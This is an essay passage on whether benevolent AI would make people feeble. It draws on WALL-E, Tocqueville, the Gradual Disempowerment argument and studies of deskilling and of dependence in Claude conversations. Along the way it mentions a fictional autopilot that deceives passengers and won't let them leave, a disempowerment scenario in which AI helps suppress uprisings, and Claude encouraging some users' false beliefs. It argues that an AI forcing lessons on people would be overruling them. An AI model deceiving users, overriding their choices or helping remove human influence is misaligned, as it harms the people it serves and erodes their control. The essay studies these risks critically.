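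We can try the same inversion on the Axiom. Viewers compare its passengers with people who live on Earth and walk to the shops, because that is the life viewers know. But a passenger might have spent forty happy years aboard, with everyone she loves in the next few cabins, when Captain McCrea announces, without asking her, that they are all moving to a rubbish heap to learn farming. Plenty of reasonable people would object in her place, and a film about them could make McCrea the villain.

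Nozick's machine is also only a rough match for the ship, because the passengers' food, comfort and conversations are real, even if much of the talking happens through screens. His view that people want to do things and be a certain sort of person, as well as have the experiences, applies better. He called someone floating in the tank an "indeterminate blob", which is close to what Stanton originally planned for his passengers.

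### The filter on values

Some of people's reaction to these examples comes from the setting. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* quotes Nozick's 1974 version, which includes a tank and electrodes attached to the brain. His 1989 version leaves these out and has friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy supply the machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against using *The Matrix* to understand the question, because the film's machines have conquered and enslaved humanity. Viewers who recoil from that life may be objecting to slavery, and could feel the same about a prison without computers.

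So the narrative filter can distort judgements of value as well as predictions. A writer who wants an audience to see that a comfortable life is bad has a reason to make the comfortable people ugly, stupid and captive too. The audience may then disapprove mostly because of those other features rather than the comfort.

One way to check is to retell the story without those things. Suppose the Axiom's passengers are fit, and many of them swim or dance every day. They know the history of Earth, they read difficult books, and a few hundred of them could repair the air supply. The ship's records are open, the passengers can vote to change its course, and a shuttle leaves for Earth every month. Machines still grow all the food, cure the sick, fly the ship and do nearly all the other necessary work.

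| Objection to life in the film | What happens to it on the retold ship |
|---|---|
| The passengers are weak and ill | It disappears |
| They know nothing and notice nothing | It disappears |
| The autopilot deceives them and won't let them leave | It disappears |
| They would die if the machines failed | It shrinks, because some of them could make repairs |
| Nobody needs anything they do | It remains |
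| The machines make the decisions that matter | It depends on whether the passengers ever overrule them |
| Robots with feelings wait on them all day | It gets worse, because they could fetch their own drinks |

The most serious remaining objection is that people would be useless. A passenger who can mend the air supply knows that a robot would do it faster, so the skill is a hobby, and Banks thought people would find a life of hobbies slightly empty. Yudkowsky may have been noticing the same problem when he took a lack of stories as a sign that something was missing. But the passengers could still need one another as friends, parents and rivals. Whether that is enough would depend partly on whether the machines had become better friends than people are and on what each passenger wanted.

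The objection about decisions is easy to miss because the passengers in the retold story can vote. But if the machines' advice is nearly always better, sensible passengers will nearly always take it, and after a century the vote may be a formality. Someone who objects to this cares about self-government, and giving the passengers stronger legs would not address that concern.

Older fiction suggests how much the bodies matter. Mr Darcy, in *Pride and Prejudice*, depends on servants for his meals, clean shirts and fires, and probably couldn't produce any of them himself. Readers object to his manners, but they don't usually find his life horrifying, perhaps because Jane Austen made him handsome and clever and gave him an estate to run. Some readers do object on behalf of the servants, as in the last row of the table.

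The retold ship isn't neutral either. Its healthy, well-read dancers make the ship attractive, so a reader may approve of the dancing and think they have approved of the dependence. It is safer to change one thing at a time. Health, skill and freedom can each be present or absent, which gives eight possible ships. Someone who would rather be a free invalid than a healthy captive has learned that freedom matters more to them than fitness, and that a good part of their dislike of the Axiom came from disliking AUTO.

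Some people will reject the premise because they think passengers with machines like that would never stay fit or keep their skills. They may be right, but they are back to predicting how the passengers would live instead of judging that life. To defend their prediction, they would need evidence of what has happened to real people who handed their tasks to machines.

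## What is known about dependence without the stories

People who think helpful machines would make us feeble can give reasons that don't come from films. Some of these arguments are older than computers. The measurements are much newer, because researchers have only recently had large numbers of AI users to test.

### A gentle despotism

In *Democracy in America* in 1840, the French political philosopher Alexis de Tocqueville concluded that the despotism democratic nations had to fear would be mild. He imagined "an immense and tutelary power" above a crowd of similar and equal people, in a passage that Liberty Fund reprints in *Tocqueville warns how administrative despotism might come to a democracy like America*. This power would provide for people's security, see to their pleasures and manage their main concerns. It would cover society with a network of small, complicated rules and soften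 people's wills without breaking them. He compared it to a parent who wants the children never to grow up.

Tocqueville also argued that people who seldom have to make choices get worse at choosing, so each decision the state takes over makes them readier to give up the next. They would still have elections, but he doubted that people who had given up running their own affairs could choose good rulers.

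He called the people he described a flock of timid and industrious animals with the government as their shepherd, so they still work hard, unlike the passengers in *WALL-E*. They have lost the habit of governing themselves but kept most of their other abilities.

He was extrapolating from tendencies he had noticed in America and Europe but had no way to measure. Many governments have since taken over pensions, schooling and much of medicine, and their citizens still strike, protest and vote them out. This counts against a strong version of his prediction, but a state that pays someone's pension leaves that person far more to do than an AI that could run their whole life would.

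### Dependence without a shepherd

In Tocqueville's argument, the state smothers people. More recent writers on AI think competition could have a similar effect with nobody in charge. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) treat dependence on AI as one result of a race between companies, in which many people lose their jobs and society comes to rely on the machines that replaced them. Hendrycks and Mazeika had argued a year earlier that people without an economic role would have little reason to learn anything.

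That last step is the easiest to dispute. People learn chess, Welsh and the violin without expecting to earn anything from them. But hardly anyone learns to run a power grid for fun, and a society that kept only its enjoyable skills could still be helpless. Stuart Russell's point about education also concerns this step, since he says that curiosity depends on a culture that passes it on.

Russell also wrote about competition in a 2023 paper with Andrew Critch. The paper describes companies that automate to act faster and then prefer to trade with other automated companies. Eventually they form a closed loop, a "production web", which needs no human workers or customers and so has no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

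Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this idea most fully. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
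3. If AI replaces the work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may deliver those results more efficiently.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company can use its money to influence laws, for example, and then use the laws to make more money.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

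Most of the argument depends on the second step. A government funded by taxes on wages needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil revenue tend to be less answerable to their people. A government also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order. If machines earned the money and kept the peace, a government could safely ignore its citizens.

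This future has no obvious villain. Every AI system in it might do exactly what its owner asked, while managers and ministers respond to the same pressures as their rivals. A revolt would have little chance of succeeding, because strikers have no leverage when nobody needs their labour, and a state with enough AI might predict and prevent an uprising.

All of this could happen without people declining physically or mentally. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be rich and well entertained while they lose their say in what the economy is for. They could all be fit and well read but less useful than the machines. Kulveit and colleagues do describe one route to enfeeblement. If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they and their employers have less reason to invest in learning it, so AI takes it over sooner.

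### Objections to gradual disempowerment

One reply is that people would notice and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a remedy in one system can weaken another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens, the citizens can buy what they need, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. This shows that the problem is difficult, not that every combination of remedies would fail. The paper proposes several remedies, including limits on AI ownership of assets and better democratic procedures.

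Another reply is that people could own the machines and live on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Their case is a good example of relative disempowerment but a poor one of the catastrophe in the sixth step, because most of them still had plenty to eat.

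The comparison with oil states has exceptions too. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil. Its example is therefore most encouraging for countries that settle who controls AI wealth before it arrives.

The most important objection for a benevolent AI future is that well-meaning AI systems would presumably warn people. If every voter and minister had a wise and honest adviser, the advisers would tell them they were giving away too much and help them negotiate an agreement to stop. Good advice wouldn't remove the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a country that held back alone could still fall behind. But countries sometimes make and enforce agreements, and honest advisers on every side ought to make this easier. The paper's proposed remedies include a similar idea, AI delegates that would argue for people's interests.

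The paper gives no probability for the whole sequence, and each step could fail. It does suggest things to measure, such as the share of the economy that goes to AI and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If those figures stayed low for decades while AI became very capable, the argument would be much weaker.

### Do people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence that experts lose a skill after working with AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used the AI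 for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

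The fall may have had other causes. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload could explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The study had no comparable group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so it can't rule this out.

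Examinations that used the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. A combined analysis of 20 earlier trials found that this kind of AI raises detection by about eight points, so one might have expected it to make up for any lost skill. The patients or the working conditions may have changed, but Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials overstated the AI's benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

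Randomised trials deal with most of these doubts, but they mostly test whether people learn a new skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions and covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. Some students practised with an ordinary chat version of OpenAI's GPT-4, others used a version that had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had only textbooks and notes.

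During practice, the students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group, and those with the tutor version did 127% better. Then everyone took an exam without AI. The ordinary GPT-4 group did 17% worse than the control group. The tutor group did about as well as the control group, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*, so even this safer version didn't teach the students more than a textbook did.

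Adults can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write all the code. That half didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz they took afterwards without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

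People need to spot errors when they check an AI's work, so missing out on this skill is worrying. The assistant was GPT-4o, which answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with AI agents, which do the work without needing such careful questions.

Together, these studies give fair support to the claim that people who let AI do a task often learn less about it, and may get worse at a task they already know. None followed people long enough to show whether the skill comes back with practice.

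### Does everybody decline?

The passengers in *WALL-E* have all declined in the same way. In the trials, the average hides large differences between people. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted them by how they used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
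| Asked questions at first, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious, so the table doesn't show that a lazy user would score 65% by asking better questions. Still, people given the same assistant used it very differently.

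*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a much larger study of competitive programmers, found a similar divide. It followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice associated with AI was correlated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users who had been on teams for two elite contests. Among newer programmers who reached one of those contests, a stronger shift towards the pattern was correlated with *better* results when AI was forbidden. The study suggests that this is a selection effect, in which the contests admit people who used AI to practise more effectively and exclude those who had AI do the work for them. The result therefore doesn't show that AI made anybody elite, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI erodes everyone's skills equally.

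Some studies find clear learning gains from AI help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Those who got help written by human tutors improved slightly less than the ChatGPT group, though that difference could be due to chance. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more, and in less time, than students in a class that used active-learning methods. The AI tutor made its students work through the reasoning themselves.

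The same paper discusses what medical educators call never-skilling, in which trainees who rely on AI from the start never acquire the skill. Who is affected might depend more on age than on character. The Polish doctors had decades of experience to fall back on, which their successors may lack.

A forecaster should therefore expect AI to widen the differences between people, at least at first. The evidence contradicts the idea that everyone who uses AI must decline, but it covers people who still had jobs, exams and contests to prepare for, so it can't show how many would make the effort without those reasons to.

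### Do people stop wanting to try?

People can lose the will to use a skill they still have. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this with fraction problems in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their first experiment, some participants solved twelve problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost access to it without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those last problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had never had the AI. There was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as giving up.

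The experiment had a flawed exclusion rule. It removed people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI, so the AI group probably kept more weak participants. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, tested people beforehand instead. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping shrank to 3 points, which could be due to chance.

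The effect was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints skipped 5%. People chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that explain part of the gap.

Some evidence suggests that getting easy answers for about 15 minutes makes people less willing to struggle with the next problem, but it is weaker than the evidence on skill. The effect may also reflect brief annoyance at losing a helpful assistant in the middle of a dull task. Skipping a few fraction problems is much less serious than losing interest in nearly everything, as the Axiom's passengers do in WALL-E.

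Two incidental findings may be more informative about temptation. When Shen and Tamkin piloted their experiment on another recruitment platform, 35% of the people they had told not to use AI used it anyway, and 25% still did in a later pilot with stricter warnings. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. A very capable and nearly free assistant would be harder to resist than the assistants in these experiments.

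### Does the carer take control?

None of the skill studies involved an AI that forced help on anyone. The nearest thing to evidence about control is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

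Researchers used a language model to look for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of badly distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

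In the worrying cases, users usually asked Claude to take over. Some wanted the exact words to send to a partner, and came back for the next message as soon as they got a reply. A few asked whether to shower or eat first. This looks much more like Tocqueville's soft guardian than like AUTO, except that here people ask the guardian for instructions.

Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowerment only when the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what is important or to act on that judgement. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where they want, so they haven't been disempowered. By this standard, most of the doctors' and students' losses would not count, but losing the ability to decide whether to leave a husband would.

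The study looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't tell whether a person was becoming more dependent over months, and it covered only one company's product. Signs of trouble became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, but this may be because different people were leaving ratings or because users had become more willing to talk about their problems.

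These findings suggest that people can hand over decisions without any struggle, and that someone watching for an AI to seize control would miss this happening. They aren't evidence about whether a future AI might seize control.

### Would anyone wake up and resist?

An awakening hero has to notice that something is wrong, and the evidence is mixed on whether people who use AI do. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who had AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned. But in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers without AI said they had learned more than those with it, and they had, so adults may have some sense of what they are missing.

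In Sharma and colleagues' study, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to the conversations that put them at risk. Most of those who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged showed no regret. Users who regretted sending a message Claude had written for them did complain, sometimes bitterly. People seem to notice a bad result more readily than a slow change in themselves.

Real societies can also notice a loss of skill without relying on a hero. Clinics routinely record how often their doctors find adenomas, and the Polish researchers discovered the fall by going back through those records. Routine tests of unaided skill could reveal similar declines among pilots, nurses or schoolchildren, though someone would still need to be able to interpret the results and want to act on them.

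No study has observed anything like a revolt against a helpful machine, and it is hard to see how an experiment could. The best available argument, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests that a late revolt would probably fail. Early resistance could be more effective, since people can still withhold their votes, labor and money at that stage.

### From one skill to a whole species

Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and the Polish study compared three-month periods, while the Axiom's passengers depended on machines for seven centuries. Nobody has measured any of the changes that would have to happen to get from these studies' results to the passengers' condition: the loss would have to spread from one skill to most skills, spread from some users to nearly everyone, and grow from a dip in performance into something people couldn't reverse.

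They could easily fail. People have always dropped some skills and picked up others. Few modern adults can light a fire without matches, but most can read, which was once rare. A programmer who never learns one library may spend the time learning something more useful. The tests also measured only the skill that the AI had taken over, not what else people had learned to do with the time and help they gained, so they would tend to find losses and miss gains.

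The most plausible way for the loss to become permanent is for the skill to stop being passed on. A doctor whose skills have slipped can practise again or learn from a colleague whose skills haven't. If a whole generation of trainees never acquired the skill, then after about forty years there would be no such colleague. People could still learn it from books, recordings and the AI itself, unless they had also lost the ability or the wish to learn.

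*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the evidence is thin. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Companies' records cover enormous numbers of users, but they show what people did with the AI, not what they learned. The paper explicitly does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. To find out, researchers could test the same large group of people every year, without AI, on both the tasks they had handed over and the ones they hadn't. A decline only on the tasks they had handed over would be ordinary specialisation, while a decline on both would be the first real support for the stories' idea of general decay.

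### A carer that teaches

The results also depend on the kind of help the AI gives. Most of the harm appeared when it handed over finished answers, which an AI that aims to keep people capable needn't do. Bastani and colleagues removed most of the harm by changing GPT-4's instructions. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, concludes that an AI that refuses to supply answers and asks about strategy can help students manage their own learning. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI assistant when it gave them feedback about their own thinking.

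A very capable AI could go much further by tracking what each person can do alone, arranging practice before a skill faded, and making sure that every town had a few people who could run the water supply. A benevolent AI would have good reason to do these things if it understood human welfare better than Williamson's humanoids did. Anyone who predicts decay under such a system has to explain why it would fail to notice the problem, or notice and do nothing.

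One possible explanation is that people wouldn't want the lessons. Companies often train their assistants on users' ratings, and the users in the Claude study gave high ratings to conversations in which they handed over their judgement. Sharma and colleagues found that a model Anthropic uses to score responses in training neither encouraged nor reliably discouraged such answers. A company whose assistant tells users to try a task themselves first could lose customers to one whose assistant simply does it.

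An AI that insisted on the lessons and chose which skills people should keep would be overruling them, even if it kept them capable. Teachers can withhold answers from children, but an adult who asks for a finished letter and gets a writing exercise has some right to be annoyed. People could instead agree to the lessons in advance, as they do when they hire a personal trainer, and choose for themselves which skills to keep.

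Lessons would also do little about gradual disempowerment. People could keep every skill they have today and still lose their influence if nobody needed those skills. To prevent that, they would have to keep some real power over the machines and the institutions that use them.
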